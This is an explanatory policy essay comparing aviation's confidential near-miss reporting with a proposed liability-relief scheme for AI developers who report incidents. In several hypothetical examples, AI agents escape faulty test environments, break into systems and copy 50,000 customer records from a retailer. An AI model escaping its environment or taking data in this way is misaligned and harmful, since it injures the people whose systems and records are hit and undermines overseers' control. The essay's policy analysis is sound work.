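The number of reports can rise because more is going wrong or because more people are speaking up. After the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in reports of near midair collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group then found that many reports had never entered the FAA's database. The FAA raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, according to *Aviation Safety*, a paper for Congress (Moore, 1987).

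Near-miss reports were also a poor guide to collisions. Pilots reported 758 near misses in 1985, more than in any of the previous three years, but the 24 midair collisions that year were the second-lowest total in two decades. Moore noted that the FAA accepted a report whenever a pilot believed there had been a near miss, however far apart the aircraft were.

Safety staff still disagree about how to interpret a fall in reports. The US Air Force's transport and refueling units, which have their own reporting program, expected 543 reports in fiscal 2025, down from 688 the year before. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats this as a problem, but the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls a similar decline among its members an encouraging sign. Months earlier, the foundation had warned that employees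 might be participating less, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

Agencies would face the same problem with cyber incidents. If reports doubled after agencies eased liability, officials could not tell from the total whether companies had become more open or AI agents had broken into more systems.

A hazard that somebody fixed because of a report would be better evidence. In one of Eisenbraun's examples, a controller directed a pilot to fly near Las Vegas at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot told NASA, which had already received a similar report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. The AI equivalent would be two developers reporting the same fault in a supplier's test environment, and the supplier fixing it before a third developer's agent escaped.

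### How the November recommendation differs

| Question | Aviation Safety Reporting System | November recommendation and December memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection? | Individuals who report | Companies |
| Who receives the report? | NASA, which cannot punish them | Not settled |
| What is excluded? | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | No published list |
| What is the deadline? | 10 days | None published |
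| How long does the policy last? | No fixed end date | Probably 12 months |

Individual pilots have stronger reasons to report than companies do. A pilot is on board the aircraft, so an uncorrected hazard could kill them, and losing a license can end their career. A pilot who hides a mistake also has a high chance of being caught, because controllers can see many mistakes on radar, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows what its agent did.

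The five-year condition would also work differently for a company. A pilot loses the waiver because of their own record, but a large developer could lose it for thousands of employees because of one team's mistake.

The FAA's separate program for airlines and other companies is a closer comparison. A company can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. These reports go straight to the regulator, so the program's value depends on how strictly officials apply the conditions.

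In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 jets. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them, and they made about 1,450 more flights before Southwest fixed the problem. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. Agencies that offer relief to AI developers could face a similar situation if a developer reports a faulty test environment but keeps using it.

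No published account names an independent recipient for reports under the November recommendation. Michael's reporting process will apparently serve the government generally, and nothing published would stop officials from passing a report to the FTC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology may be the closest equivalent to NASA, because it has technical staff and does not bring enforcement cases. It could receive the reports, remove the names and share the lessons.

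The biggest difference is the kind of event. In aviation, an accident generally involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and ASRS covers less serious events. Reynard pointed out that most of these create no legal liability. An agent that has copied 50,000 customer records from a retailer has already done harm, which is more like an accident than a near miss. If agencies followed aviation's example, they would deny the developer both confidentiality and a waiver, but would protect a developer that found the open internet connection before any agent used it.

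Excluding completed break-ins from the liability relief would make it easier to defend. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* ("AI: the United States wants to let the models play in peace", 2026) presented the recommendation as leniency for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. But the exclusion would give developers no new reason to report completed break-ins, which officials want to hear about.

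### Proposals for a similar system for AI

Several papers have proposed borrowing from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls an AI reporting system a critical first step toward using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. It cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's reporting rules for AI would work better if reporting were separate from liability and independent bodies investigated incidents. The paper warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. The task force's public warning on the day Anthropic published its October report shows why a company might worry that its reports will be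 politicized.

Voluntary systems for reporting AI incidents already exist, but they give companies little reason to use them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases that offered people no incentive to report. Together they listed 1,562 incidents in May 2024, fewer than the reports NASA now receives in a typical week. The comparison with NASA isn't entirely fair, because one of the databases, the AI Incident Database, collects cases that have already appeared in the news, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains. It therefore cannot show how many undisclosed incidents developers would report in exchange for protection.

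Near misses may be the most promising place to start. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries' reporting systems partly by whether they cover near misses and whether officials publish records of how they handle specific incidents. Published records would also let developers see that their reports led to something. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

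One weakness of the aviation model is that NASA's method of removing names from reports would protect an AI developer less well than it protects a pilot. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and a description of an agent's test environment could easily identify the developer even with names removed.

Removing names from reports would also leave victims such as the retailer uninformed, as confidential reports did in the report-or-hide calculation. An agency could require the developer to notify the retailer before qualifying for relief, but the retailer could then sue.

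Another option is to protect individual engineers, who resemble pilots more than AI companies do. But engineers have no federal license to lose, so a regulator's waiver would offer them little. They may worry more about being fired, and would need protection against that.

In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC opposed a Senate proposal to limit large technology companies' cyber liability while they were rapidly rolling out AI. An aviation-style waiver would limit liability less than that proposal, because it would apply only to inadvertent violations and would not affect private lawsuits or state enforcement.

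Other critics want to make reporting mandatory. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) discusses mandatory incident reporting as one of the gaps in AI regulation. Reynard argued that mandatory systems may collect more reports, but that people often write more superficial reports when they have no choice and doubt how officials will use the information.

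American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, while ASRS collects voluntary reports of near misses. Congress could do the same for AI by requiring developers to report completed break-ins and protecting those that voluntarily report near misses.
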